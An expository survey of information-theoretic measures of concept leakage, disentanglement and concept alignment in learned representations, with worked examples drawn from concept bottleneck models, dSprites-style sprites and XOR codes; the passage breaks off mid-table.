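# Information-theoretic accounts of alignment, disentanglement and leakage in learned representations

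## Learned concepts and the measures of information applied to them

A machine-learning model computes its output from internal variables, which together form its representation of the input. Some designers want each variable to stand for a concept that people already use, such as the colour of a bird's wings, so that the variables help explain the output. Information theory measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and researchers use it to check whether each variable represents the concept it is named after. They test for disentanglement (each variable depends on at most one property of the world), alignment (a person can also match the variable to the right concept) and leakage (the variable contains information it should exclude). Alignment in this sense is unrelated to whether an AI system shares human values.

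The check is necessary because a variable can predict its concept well and still carry other information. Suppose a bird classifier's variable for "has black wings" is right about the wings in nearly every photograph, but also takes slightly higher values when the bird is sitting on water. A user who reads "cormorant, because of the black wings" will misunderstand the model, because the water also raised the variable's value. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the training objective, which rewards a variable for predicting its concept but never penalises it for carrying other information. They trained several kinds of concept model on MPI3D and Shapes3D, two image collections with known factors, and all of them predicted the concepts with 100% accuracy. The standard model's variables still removed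 28% (MPI3D) and 18% (Shapes3D) of the uncertainty about factors that mattered for the label but were missing from the concept list, beyond what the concepts explained. For factors with no bearing on the label, the figures were 7% and 21%.

### From the world to the model's variables

A causal diagram shows where the extra information can come from:

U → G → X → M → Ŷ

The generative factors G = (G₁, G₂, …) are the properties of the world that cause the input X, such as a bird's wing colour, its size and the background. The model computes its representation M = (M₁, M₂, …) from X, and its prediction Ŷ from M. The true label Y depends on some of the factors. U is an unobserved common cause that makes the factors correlate. In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) treat these relations as a structural causal model, in which each variable is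 a function of its direct causes and some independent noise. They use M_J for the part of the representation that a person should be able to interpret, G_I for the factors that M_J should encode, and G_-I for all the other factors.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) gives an example in which three of four people with earrings wear a necklace, against one of four people without earrings. Neither item causes the other; dressing up is a common cause of both. Among dressed-up people, three of four wear a necklace whether or not they have earrings, so once the common cause is known, the earrings give no further information about the necklace.

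The intervention do(G₁ ← g) sets G₁ to the constant g, deleting every arrow into G₁ and leaving the rest of the diagram unchanged. Suppose that half the people in Park's example wear earrings, which means that half wear a necklace (½ · ¾ + ½ · ¼). Seeing earrings on someone raises the probability of a necklace from ½ to ¾, but putting earrings on a person chosen at random leaves it at ½, because the intervention removes the link between earrings and dressing up. A learned variable may likewise vary with the background because the encoder responds to the background, or only because black-winged birds tend to appear against certain backgrounds. Observation alone does not distinguish the two cases. Factors can also cause one another, in which case intervening on one changes the other. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, heating a piece of metal changes its colour.

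### Concept bottleneck models

Concept bottleneck models are the main test bed for these ideas. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built them from two functions. A concept encoder g maps the input to the learned concepts, Ĉ = g(X), and a label head f maps those to the prediction, Ŷ = f(Ĉ). Ĉ corresponds to M_J and is the head's only input. Training requires annotated concepts C for every example. One of their two datasets, CUB, has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 yes-or-no attributes. Because the annotations were noisy, the team took a majority vote within each species. For example, if more than half of the crows had the label "black wings", every crow got it. The other dataset has 36,369 knee x-rays, with ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, and a grade for the severity of arthritis.

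The head can receive a concept in several forms. The encoder first produces a logit, which can be any real number, and the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−logit)) turns it into a probability, so a logit of 2.2 becomes 0.90. Logit models pass the logit to the head, soft models pass the probability, and hard models pass only a 0 or a 1. Papers use "hard" in different ways. In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), it means thresholding the probability at 0.5. Park's hard models average the head's output over binary vectors, weighted by their predicted probabilities. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, use the word only for binary models whose encoder and head are trained separately. Some later designs represent each concept with a vector instead of a single number.

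A soft value, which is a probability, can carry information beyond the concept itself. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) explain in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that this probability depends on how far the input lies from the classifier's decision boundary. Two pictures of birds with equally black wings can therefore get different values because of other differences between the pictures.

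How much of this room the model uses depends on training. Write L_C for the concept loss and L_Y for the label loss.

- Independent training fits g to the annotations by minimising L_C(g(X), C), and separately fits f to the true concepts by minimising L_Y(f(C), Y).
- Sequential training fits g in the same way, freezes it, and then fits f to the predicted concepts by minimising L_Y(f(g(X)), Y).
- Joint training fits both at once by minimising L_Y(f(g(X)), Y) + λ L_C(g(X), C).

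The weight λ sets the price of getting concepts wrong. As λ approaches 0 the model becomes an ordinary classifier with no concepts, and as λ grows without limit joint training approaches sequential training. Independent training has a drawback of its own, which *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes as a mismatch: the head learns from true concepts and then has to work with predicted ones. Koh and colleagues obtained these error rates on CUB, with λ = 0.01 for the joint model:

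| Training | Species error | Concept error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary classifier | 17.5% | 9.3% (concepts recovered afterwards) |

Later results cast doubt on the apparent advantage of joint training here, which was fewer mistakes about species and no more about concepts. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, compared hard and soft concepts under joint and independent training on CUB. Concept accuracy was 95.6% in all four combinations. Species accuracy was 70.8% for the soft model with joint training and between 63.9% and 65.0% for the other three. This pattern would be expected if the label loss pushed extra information into the soft values, although accuracies alone cannot prove it.

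*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) provides a more direct test, using x-ray models trained with a single concept each. Predicting the severity grade from the true value of one concept gave a root mean square error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The joint models, which were supposed to use only a prediction of that concept, had lower errors, between 0.44 and 0.50, so their learned variable must have held more information about the grade than the concept does. Margeloiu and colleagues also found that the parts of the image with the most influence on "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, but they concede that existing methods for mapping this influence may suit these models badly.

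Parisini and colleagues show the effect of λ on a synthetic task with two binary concepts, where the label is 1 if either concept is present. In the hard model, the learned values for the first concept cluster near 0 and 1, matching the true concept, except for some uncertain cases near 0.5. With soft concepts and λ = 1, the values also begin to separate by the label and by the second concept. At λ = 0.01, their distribution looks more like the label's than the first concept's.

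Users can also intervene on a concept bottleneck model by replacing a predicted concept with its true value and letting the head recompute the label. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, notes that this is appealing when the concept is easier to judge than the label, as when a user can see that a bird has black wings but can't easily name its species. On the x-rays, Koh and colleagues cut their models' error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 by correcting two concepts. A joint model with λ = 0.01 got slightly worse when they replaced its concepts with true values, presumably because its head had learned to rely on something other than the concepts. Logit models have no true value to copy in, so they used the 5th or 95th percentile of the logit in the training data.

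These operations act on Ĉ, inside the model, not on G. For example, if swelling predicts arthritis without causing it, correcting the model's variable for swelling can improve the prediction, but reducing the swelling in the patient's knee would not change the arthritis.

Post-hoc explainers instead look for concepts in a model already trained without them. TCAV, a well-known example, applies linear concept classifiers to the network's internal activations. The concepts it extracts may not capture what the network uses, a problem known as unfaithfulness. Koh and colleagues add that even when a direction in the activations predicts a concept well, there is no clear way to change that concept alone. The same questions about what information a variable carries apply to M_J in a bottleneck model and to the extracted concepts in a post-hoc explainer.

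### Entropy and mutual information

Marconato and colleagues illustrate leakage with dSprites, a collection of pictures of a white shape on a black background. A reduced version is small enough to calculate by hand. Let the sprite be a square or a heart, small or large, and at the bottom left or the top right, with each property an independent fair coin flip. There are eight equally likely pictures. Shape and size are the factors the model should carry (G_I), and position is the excluded one (G_-I). Now take a soft variable M₁ for "is a heart":

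| | Bottom left | Top right |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Heart | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Thresholding the value at 0.5 always recovers the shape, so concept accuracy is 100%. But the exact value also reveals the position.

The **entropy** of a variable A, H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a), is the uncertainty about A in bits. For shape it is −½ log₂ ½ − ½ log₂ ½ = 1 bit, and for the whole picture it is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The conditional entropy H(A|B) is the average uncertainty about A that remains after learning B.

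**Mutual information**, I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B), is the reduction in uncertainty about A from knowing B. It is symmetric, and it is zero exactly when A and B are independent. For the variable above, I(M₁;position) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit and I(M₁;size) = 1 − 1 = 0. Partial dependence gives values in between. In the jewellery example, knowing about the earrings leaves −¾ log₂ ¾ − ¼ log₂ ¼ = 0.811 bits of uncertainty about the necklace, so the two share 1 − 0.811 = 0.189 bits.

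**Conditional mutual information**, I(A;B|K) = H(A|K) − H(A|B,K), is the same reduction in uncertainty for someone who already knows a third variable, K. It can be smaller than I(A;B), as with earrings and necklace, which share 0 bits given whether a person is dressed up. It can also be larger. Let M₂ be 1 for a heart at the bottom left or a square at the top right, and 0 otherwise. Knowing only M₂ leaves the two positions equally likely, so I(M₂;position) = 0. Someone who also knows the shape can work out the position, so I(M₂;position|shape) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

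**The chain rule** splits the information about several variables into a sum with one term per variable: I(A;B,K) = I(A;B) + I(A;K|B). For the soft variable, I(M₁;shape,position) = I(M₁;shape) + I(M₁;position|shape) = 1 + 1 = 2 bits, twice the amount expected from its name.

**The data-processing inequality** states that processing cannot create information. If A affects K only through B, as in A → B → K, then I(A;K) ≤ I(A;B) and I(A;K) ≤ I(B;K). Rounding M₁ to 0 or 1 cuts its information about position from 1 bit to 0, and no later computation on the rounded value alone can restore it. The inequality limits only the amount of information, so a one-bit variable can hold either position or shape. Galliamov and colleagues apply it to a concept layer C computed from an earlier layer Z, where it gives I(X;C) ≤ I(X;Z). They still penalise I(X;C) itself because, they argue, compressing Z may still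 let unwanted information reach the concepts.

### Log loss and conditional entropy

Mutual information is a property of probability distributions, while experiments produce predictors and their losses. The usual loss for classification, log loss or cross-entropy, connects the two. Let q(y|m) be the probability that some predictor gives to label y after seeing M = m, and let p(y|m) be the true conditional probability. The expected log loss is E[−log₂ q(Y|M)]. Adding and subtracting log₂ p(Y|M) inside the expectation gives

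E[−log₂ q(Y|M)] = H(Y|M) + E[log₂ (p(Y|M) / q(Y|M))].

The last term is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p, which is never negative and is zero only if q equals p. So the best achievable log loss for predicting Y from M is H(Y|M). By the same argument, the best achievable log loss for predicting Y with no input is H(Y). The difference between these two losses is H(Y) − H(Y|M) = I(M;Y).

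For a case with numbers, let the label be the sprite's position and let M₃ be a binary variable that matches it three times in four, whichever the position. A predictor that gives probability ¾ to the position M₃ indicates has a loss of 0.811 bits, the minimum. An overconfident one that gives 0.9 has a loss of −¾ log₂ 0.9 − ¼ log₂ 0.1 = 0.944 bits, and the excess of 0.133 bits is the divergence. Guessing without M₃ costs 1 bit, so M₃ is worth 0.189 bits. (Training software usually reports log loss in natural units; dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits.)

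*Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training* (2020) uses this decomposition to show that a trained network's loss gives a lower bound on the information in a representation, provided that H(Y) is known. A network that predicts badly may fail to use information that the representation contains. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) concludes that the most accurate predictor available should be used because it gives the tightest bound, and *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) adds that the result depends on training to convergence and on a suitable family of predictors. The percentages that Almudévar and colleagues report for MPI3D and Shapes3D are also estimated from log loss. They trained one classifier to predict an excluded factor from the true concepts and another to predict it from the concepts together with the representation,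 then divided the difference in log loss by the factor's entropy. Either loss can exceed its minimum, so the difference can be too high or too low.

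## When a representation is disentangled

Researchers use "disentangled" to describe both factors in the world and variables in a model. Factors are disentangled if someone could change any one without changing the others. A representation is disentangled if each of its variables depends on at most one factor.

### Factors that can change independently

Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2018), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, begin with the factors. Like earrings and necklaces, disentangled factors may still correlate: in their example, 3D printers can make certain shapes only in certain colours, yet painting an object leaves its shape alone. Marconato and colleagues require, for every factor G_i and every set S of other factors, that

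p(G_i | U, do(G_S ← g)) = p(G_i | U).

The condition is that once the common cause U is known, setting other factors from outside does not change the probabilities for G_i. The temperature and colour of heated metal fail this condition because the temperature causes the colour.

Whether a representation is disentangled can depend on how someone chooses to describe the world. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a circuit with a resistor. An engineer can measure the resistor's temperature, resistance, current and voltage separately but cannot vary all four independently, because temperature determines resistance, and current and resistance together determine voltage. A model with variables for only temperature and current would therefore hold as much information as a model with all four. Joshi and colleagues argue that the right level of description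 depends on the task, and that nobody can determine it from the representation alone.

### One factor per variable

Suter and colleagues test a representation by intervention: hold G_i at some value, force the other factors to new values, and check whether M_j moves. They measure the movement by the post-interventional disagreement, or PIDA. In the general form that Marconato and colleagues give it,

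PIDA(G_i, M_j | g_i, g_-i) = d( p(M_j | do(G_i ← g_i)), p(M_j | do(G_i ← g_i, G_-i ← g_-i)) ).

Here d is a divergence, which is zero only when its two distributions are the same. In the left-hand distribution the other factors vary as they usually do, and in the right-hand one they are stuck at g_-i. EMPIDA takes the worst case over g_-i and then averages over g_i:

EMPIDA(G_i, M_j) = E over g_i of [ max over g_-i of PIDA(G_i, M_j | g_i, g_-i) ].

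The representation is disentangled if every M_j has some factor G_i for which EMPIDA(G_i, M_j) = 0.

In the sprite example, the soft variable M₁ for "is a heart" has values 0.1 and 0.2 for squares and 0.8 and 0.9 for hearts, with the higher value in each pair for the top right. Suter and colleagues' original d is the distance between means. With the shape set to heart, the mean is 0.85, and forcing the position moves it by 0.05 in either direction. Squares also give 0.05, so EMPIDA(shape, M₁) = 0.05. Holding the position fixed instead gives 0.35, and holding the size fixed gives 0.4. The smallest of the three is above zero, so M₁ is not disentangled, although shape comes close. Suter and colleagues turn EMPIDA into an interventional robustness score by dividing it by the largest deviation from the overall mean and subtracting the result from 1, which gives shape a score of 1 − 0.05/0.4 =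 0.875.

Marconato and colleagues replaced the distance between means because a variable can depend on a factor even when its mean stays the same. For example, a noisy variable might always be 0.8 for a heart at the bottom left, and 0.7 or 0.9 with equal chance for a heart at the top right. The mean is 0.8 in both places, but the position can be determined from the exact value.

The definition allows two variables to encode the same factor, as when a model stores an angle as its sine and cosine. It also allows a variable to be constant, so a disentangled representation can leave out factors altogether. When Joshi and colleagues dropped nine of ten factors from a representation, its score on DCI, a widely used measure of disentanglement, remained perfect.

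### The same condition in bits

Suppose the factors are discrete and every combination of their values has a positive probability. Then

EMPIDA(G_i, M_j) = 0 exactly when I(M_j; G_-i | G_i) = 0.

The proof relies on the diagram U → G → X → M. Since U affects M only through G, M_j has the same distribution whether all the factors are set to g or observed to equal g: p(m_j | do(G ← g)) = p(m_j | g).

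- *From interventions to information.* If EMPIDA is zero, then p(m_j | g_i, g_-i) = p(m_j | do(G_i ← g_i)) for every g_i and g_-i. The right-hand side does not contain g_-i. So M_j is independent of G_-i given G_i, and the conditional information is zero.
- *From information to interventions.* If the conditional information is zero, then p(m_j | g_i, g_-i) is the same for every g_-i that occurs together with g_i, which by assumption means every g_-i. Under do(G_i ← g_i), the distribution of M_j is an average of these identical distributions. It therefore equals each of them, and PIDA is zero throughout.

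By the chain rule, the condition is also equivalent to I(M_j; G) = I(M_j; G_i), which means M_j carries as much information about G_i alone as about all the factors together. The soft variable fails because it carries 2 bits about the picture but only 1 about the shape.

The argument from information to interventions requires the assumption that every combination of factors can occur. Suppose hearts appear only at the top right and squares only at the bottom left. A variable that encodes only position then satisfies I(M_j; position, size | shape) = 0, because shape determines position, and it would be misclassified as a shape variable. Moving a heart to the bottom left would reveal the error, because the variable would change while the shape stayed the same. Weaker correlations between factors preserve the equivalence but make leakage harder to measure.

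The two quantities are zero in the same cases but can otherwise differ widely. For the soft variable, the conditional information is 1 bit given either the shape or the position, so it is no basis for calling M₁ a shape variable. EMPIDA is, at 0.05 for shape against 0.35 for position, because it depends on how far the value moves. The two quantities also differ when rare events have large effects. Suppose a 0-or-1 variable matches the shape except at one unusual position, where it flips, and that this position occurs 1% of the time whatever the shape. Given the shape, the variable has only 0.08 bits of information about the other factors, but its EMPIDA for shape is 0.99 out of a possible 1. Which quantity matters more depends on whether the user cares about typical inputs or the worst one.

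Suter and colleagues found disagreements of this kind when they compared five kinds of trained variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that encodes each input as a distribution over a few latent variables and learns to reconstruct the input from a sample. A score based on the mutual information between each variable and each factor was between 0.86 and 0.92 for all five, but the robustness score ranged from 0.33 for the plain VAE to 0.72. One variable was in the top third by mutual information and the bottom 4% by robustness. It followed the sprite's scale closely, but changes of position or orientation could also shift it considerably. They attributed the discrepancy partly to noise and partly to effects that build up over several factors, which comparing one factor at a time can miss.

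### Independent variables can still be entangled

Many methods for learning disentangled representations try to make the latent variables statistically independent. The usual measure of dependence is the **total correlation**,

TC(M) = Σ_j H(M_j) − H(M),

which is zero exactly when the variables are jointly independent. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, found this quantity inside the ordinary VAE objective. A VAE pays a penalty when its encodings differ from a fixed prior, usually a set of independent Gaussians. Chen and colleagues split the average penalty into three terms: the information between M and the input, the total correlation, and the distance of each single variable from its own prior. An earlier method, β-VAE, multiplies all three by a weight β above 1, which also discourages the model from storing information about the input.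 Their β-TCVAE raises the weight on total correlation alone.

A small example shows why zero total correlation is not enough. Let G₁ and G₂ be independent fair bits and let the representation be

M = (G₁, G₁ XOR G₂),

where XOR is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. The four values of M are equally likely, so TC = 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. Like the earlier sprite variable that reveals the position only to someone who knows the shape, M₂ has no information about either factor alone, but I(M₂;G₂|G₁) = I(M₂;G₁|G₂) = 1 bit. No choice of factor makes the conditional information zero, so M is entangled. In interventional terms, flipping either factor while holding the other fixed always flips M₂.

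Disentangled variables can also be dependent. In the jewellery example, a model that copies "earrings" and "necklace" faithfully into two variables is disentangled, even though those variables share 0.189 bits of information. A penalty on total correlation would push the model away from this faithful copy. Chen and colleagues report a strong link between low total correlation and disentanglement, but they first showed it on images whose factors they had sampled independently, so a faithful copy would already have zero total correlation.

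The penalty may not even make the variables that people use independent. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) point out in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that these methods apply the penalty to random samples from the encoder, while users normally use the encoder's mean as the representation. As they strengthened the penalty, total correlation generally fell in the samples but rose in the means. One method, DIP-VAE-I, avoided this by penalising correlations among the means directly.

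### The mutual information gap

Chen and colleagues also proposed a score for models whose true factors are known. For each factor, find the variable with the most information about it and subtract the information in the runner-up. Dividing by the factor's entropy and averaging over the K factors gives the **mutual information gap**:

MIG = (1/K) Σ_k [ I(M_j(k); G_k) − max over j ≠ j(k) of I(M_j; G_k) ] / H(G_k),

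where M_j(k) is the best variable for G_k. They subtract the runner-up to guard against two problems. If the model has rotated the factors, several variables hold some information about each of them and the gap shrinks. It also shrinks if a second variable duplicates the first, which Chen and colleagues regard as unnecessary.

For M = (G₁, G₁ XOR G₂), the gap is 1 for G₁ and 0 for G₂, so MIG is ½. Now give G₂ a variable of its own and keep the mixture:

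M = (G₁, G₂, G₁ XOR G₂).

For each of G₁ and G₂, one variable has 1 bit of information about it and the other two have none. MIG is therefore (1 + 1)/2 = 1, the maximum, although the third variable is a pure mixture. Total correlation detects the problem, since it equals 3 − 2 = 1 bit, even though any two of the three variables are independent.

A simpler encoding also gets a MIG of 1. It puts both factors into one four-valued variable and makes the other variable constant, so each factor has one fully informative variable and a runner-up with no information. MIG measures whether a factor's information is concentrated in one variable, but disentanglement depends on whether that variable holds anything besides its factor. Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity score, one of six metrics that Locatello and colleagues tested, instead compares the two leading factors for each variable. It would catch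 the four-valued variable, but it has nothing to compare in the XOR variable, which has zero information about either factor alone.

### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, deals with combinations of variables directly. Tokui and Sato (2021), in *Disentanglement Analysis with Partial Information Decomposition*, apply it by taking a factor G_k as the target and dividing the representation into one variable, M_j, and all the rest, M_-j. They split the information about the factor into four non-negative parts:

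I(G_k; M) = Red + Unq(M_j) + Unq(M_-j) + Syn.

Information about a factor is redundant (Red) if it is available from both M_j and the remaining variables separately, unique (Unq) if it is available from only one of them, and synergistic (Syn) if it appears only when the two are combined. In M = (G₁, G₁ XOR G₂), the 1 bit about G₁ is unique to the first variable, and the 1 bit about G₂ is synergistic. Tokui and Sato want each factor's information to be unique to one variable.

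The parts also have to satisfy I(G_k; M_j) = Red + Unq(M_j) and I(G_k; M_-j) = Red + Unq(M_-j). That makes three equations for four unknowns, so ordinary mutual information does not determine the split. Tokui and Sato get round this with bounds that hold for any definition meeting the equations. Subtracting the last two gives

I(G_k; M_j) − I(G_k; M_-j) = Unq(M_j) − Unq(M_-j) ≤ Unq(M_j).

Their score, UniBound, takes the largest such difference for each factor (or 0 if all are negative), divides it by the factor's entropy and averages the results over all factors. Unlike MIG, it compares the best variable with all the others together. In the three-variable example, G₂ and the XOR jointly determine G₁, so the difference is 1 − 1 = 0 and UniBound is 0.

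Five small representations of the same two bits show how far the scores stray from the definition:

| Representation | Disentangled? | Total correlation | MIG | UniBound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (G₁, G₂) | Yes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (G₁, G₁ XOR G₂) | No | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| (G₁, G₂, G₁ XOR G₂) | No | 1 bit | 1 | 0 |
| (G₁, G₁, G₂) | Yes | 1 bit | ½ | ½ |
| Both factors in one variable, the other constant | No | 0 | 1 | 1 |

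UniBound corrects MIG's error on the third row but makes the same errors as MIG on the last two. It penalizes a harmless copy and gives a perfect score to a variable that encodes all the factors.

The correction matters for learned representations. Tokui and Sato took a representation with five factors, each in its own slightly noisy variable, and appended a rotated copy of all five variables. As the noise in the copy became negligible, UniBound fell to 0 while MIG stayed at about 90% of its original value. They then trained VAEs on dSprites and 3DShapes. On dSprites, FactorVAE had a higher MIG than β-VAE but a low UniBound, because it spread redundant information about a factor over several variables. β-TCVAE separated position and scale but encoded orientation synergistically, much as the XOR variable encodes G₂.

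The main objection to the decomposition is that researchers have not agreed on how to define redundancy. *Disentangled Representations via Synergy Minimization* (2017) reports no consensus on how to measure synergy, and four years later Tokui and Sato still had no agreed definitions to cite. Definitions can disagree even in simple cases. Suppose position Z is a single factor with four equally likely corners, A encodes left or right, and B encodes top or bottom. Each variable gives 1 bit about Z, and together they give 2. One definition, which *Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory* (2022) adopts, finds the unique information in A about Z by minimising I(Z;A|B) over all joint distributions that preserve the distributions of the pairs (Z,A) and (Z,B). Here it gives each variable 1 unique bit and no redundancy. Williams and Beer's original measure takes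 the smaller of the amounts that A and B reveal about each corner. Both reveal 1 bit about every corner, so this measure finds 1 redundant bit and 1 synergistic bit, even though the variables are independent and describe different directions. Tokui and Sato's bounds allow both answers. Their approach is safe when the bounds are tight, as in the XOR examples, but uninformative when they are wide.

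### Why unlabelled data are not enough

All of these scores require the true factors. Locatello and colleagues proved that no method can find the disentangled representation of arbitrary data from unlabelled data alone. Their theorem covers two or more continuous, independent factors. It states that infinitely many invertible maps f give f(G) the same distribution as G, while making every coordinate of f(G) depend on every factor. The proof constructs these maps in four steps.

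1. Replace each factor by its percentile, which is uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each percentile into a standard Gaussian value.
3. Apply a rotation or reflection whose matrix has no zero entries. A cloud of independent standard Gaussians looks the same from every direction, so the new coordinates are again independent standard Gaussians, but each one mixes all the old ones.
4. Undo the second step and then the first, which restores the original distributions.

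For example, if G₁ and G₂ are independent standard Gaussians, so are (G₁ + G₂)/√2 and (G₁ − G₂)/√2. Let f map the first pair to the second, and suppose the world produces images by a function g(G). A world with factors f(G) and the function g(f⁻¹(·)) would produce the same images with the same probabilities. A representation that is disentangled with respect to G is entangled with respect to f(G), and the images contain no evidence about which set of factors is real. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that the result holds even with infinite data.

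The XOR example is similar but uses bits. Someone who sees only sprites could describe them by shape and position, or by shape and whether the picture is "a heart at the bottom left or a square at the top right". If all combinations are equally likely, both descriptions consist of two independent fair bits and fit the pictures perfectly. People find the second description absurd, but that preference comes from them, not from the distribution of pictures.

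Locatello and colleagues left open the possibility that disentanglement works in practice, since real data may have structure that a method can exploit. They argued that the method must supply an assumption, or inductive bias, that suits the data. They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven data sets. The choice of training objective explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Adding the strength of the penalty raised this to 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. They found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. Settings that had scored well on another data set and another metric did at least as well as a random choice in only 54.9% of trials.

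### What identifiability results assume

A set of factors is identifiable if any model that fits the data, within some class of models, must recover them up to harmless changes, usually reordering the variables and rescaling or relabelling each one separately. Every identifiability result narrows the class enough to exclude maps like f. Joshi and colleagues list several established ways to do this, such as using extra observed information about each example or the order of events in time, or assuming that only a few factors interact. Another is to use data from several environments, as *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025) does for linear models with factors that may cause each other.

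More recent work tries to manage without such extra data. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, make an assumption about how the factors affect the observation. Let x = f(z) be the function that turns factors into an image. They require that the change in x from nudging one factor is always at right angles to the change from nudging any other:

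(∂f/∂z_i)ᵀ (∂f/∂z_j) = 0 for all i ≠ j.

The function x = (z₁ + z₂, z₁ − z₂) meets this condition because its two directions of change, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are at right angles, but x = (z₁ + z₂, z₂) does not. The proof also requires f to be smooth and invertible, and any interaction between factors to be visible when the factors vary one at a time. Under these conditions, independent factors are identifiable as long as at most one is Gaussian. The limit on Gaussian factors is necessary because rotating two of them can preserve both their distribution and the right angles.

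They extend the result to dependent factors by assuming that all combinations of factor values can occur. They illustrate this with the position of a ball on a field, which can be described by x and y or by the distance and angle from some point. Both pairs pass the right-angle test, so that test cannot distinguish them. But on a rectangular field, every x can occur with every y, while the longest distances are possible only towards the corners. Of the two pairs, only x and y therefore satisfy the assumption. The conditional-information test relies on a similar assumption and also fails when some combinations never occur.

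Simon and colleagues' theorem is compatible with the impossibility result, although they present it as a challenge, because Locatello and colleagues ruled out success on arbitrary data and the right-angle condition excludes most data-generating functions. The new theorem adds a specific and fairly natural candidate for the missing assumption. Simon and colleagues also treat the condition as part of what makes something a concept. This is harder to accept when people need to understand the model, because their concepts may overlap in their effects on an image.

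Other recent results use different restrictions. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) likewise restricts the generating mechanisms and assumes very little about the factors' distribution. It identifies groups of variables, even when the generator is not invertible. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) recovers discrete factors from observations alone, for restricted families of generators and distributions. These restrictions must rule out the XOR recoding of two fair bits, or the theorem would be false. Earlier work on recovering discrete factors often needed anchor features, observed features tied to a single factor.

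Even successful identification does not determine the order of the variables or the labels of their values. A person still has to work out which variable represents shape and which of its values means "heart".

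## When a representation is aligned with a person's concepts

Marconato and colleagues call the matching of variables to concepts "name transfer". They picture a person with one knob for each factor in the world and a display of the model's variables. The person turns a knob, sees which variable changes, and gives that variable the knob's name. Turning a knob is an intervention on one factor, so turning the size knob makes a sprite larger without moving it or changing its shape.

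In practice, researchers use data instead of the knobs. When a model has learned its variables without labels, they feed it annotated examples and look for the variable that best matches each annotation. The variables in a concept bottleneck model are named after the annotations it trains on, but users should still be able to match variables to annotations themselves.

### The two conditions

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022), in *GlanceNets*, gave the first version of the definition, and their 2023 paper extends it to noisy variables. A representation is aligned if each variable that people should be able to interpret has the form

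M_j = μ_j(G_π(j), N_j),

where π(j) is the factor that variable j stands for, μ_j is a function and N_j is independent noise. Two conditions apply:

- **D1, no mixing.** As long as G_π(j) stays fixed, forcing the other factors to new values does not change the distribution of M_j. Every factor in G_I also has at least one variable.
- **D2, monotonicity.** As G_π(j) increases, the average of M_j over the noise either always rises or always falls.

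The proof by Marconato and colleagues that D1 is equivalent to disentanglement covers only the mixing. A disentangled representation can leave out a factor, which D1 forbids. Because π assigns each interpretable variable to a factor in G_I, D1 also keeps the excluded factors out of those variables, so an aligned representation cannot leak.

D2 is needed because a variable can depend on a single factor and still be uninterpretable. Copying or rescaling a factor clearly preserves its meaning. D2 allows the wider class of monotonic functions, a conservative choice that still lets a person tell which way the variable will move when the factor changes.

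D2 concerns only averages, so satisfying it implies little about how informative a variable is. Suppose a 0-or-1 variable is 1 with probability 0.51 for hearts and 0.49 for squares, whatever their size and position. This variable satisfies both conditions but carries only about 0.0003 bits of information about the shape.

D2 also accepts a variable that runs opposite to its concept. For a yes-or-no concept, any variable whose average changes with the concept is monotonic, including one that is high when the wings are *not* black. A person with a knob would notice the reversal, but a user who trusts the printed name would not. In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) give an example in which a variable called "unum" (one) responds to zeros and one called "nulla" (none) responds to ones. The model still decides correctly whether a digit is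 even, so its output does not reveal the swap. They point out that the right names cannot be identified without extra information. Designers can supply it by fixing the names during training, or by using a probe (a small predictor trained on the finished model's variables) to find the right match and relabel the variables.

### Why mutual information cannot express D2

If every combination of factor values can occur, the no-mixing part of D1 can be written using mutual information, as I(M_j; G_-π(j) | G_π(j)) = 0. D2 can't be written this way, because mutual information stays the same under any one-to-one recoding. Suppose f gives each value of M a different new value. Then I(f(M);G) ≤ I(M;G) by the data-processing inequality. M can also be computed from f(M), so I(M;G) ≤ I(f(M);G), and the two are equal.

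For example, let a sprite's size take eight equally likely values, and compare two variables:

| Size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity code | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Shuffled code | 5 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 4 |

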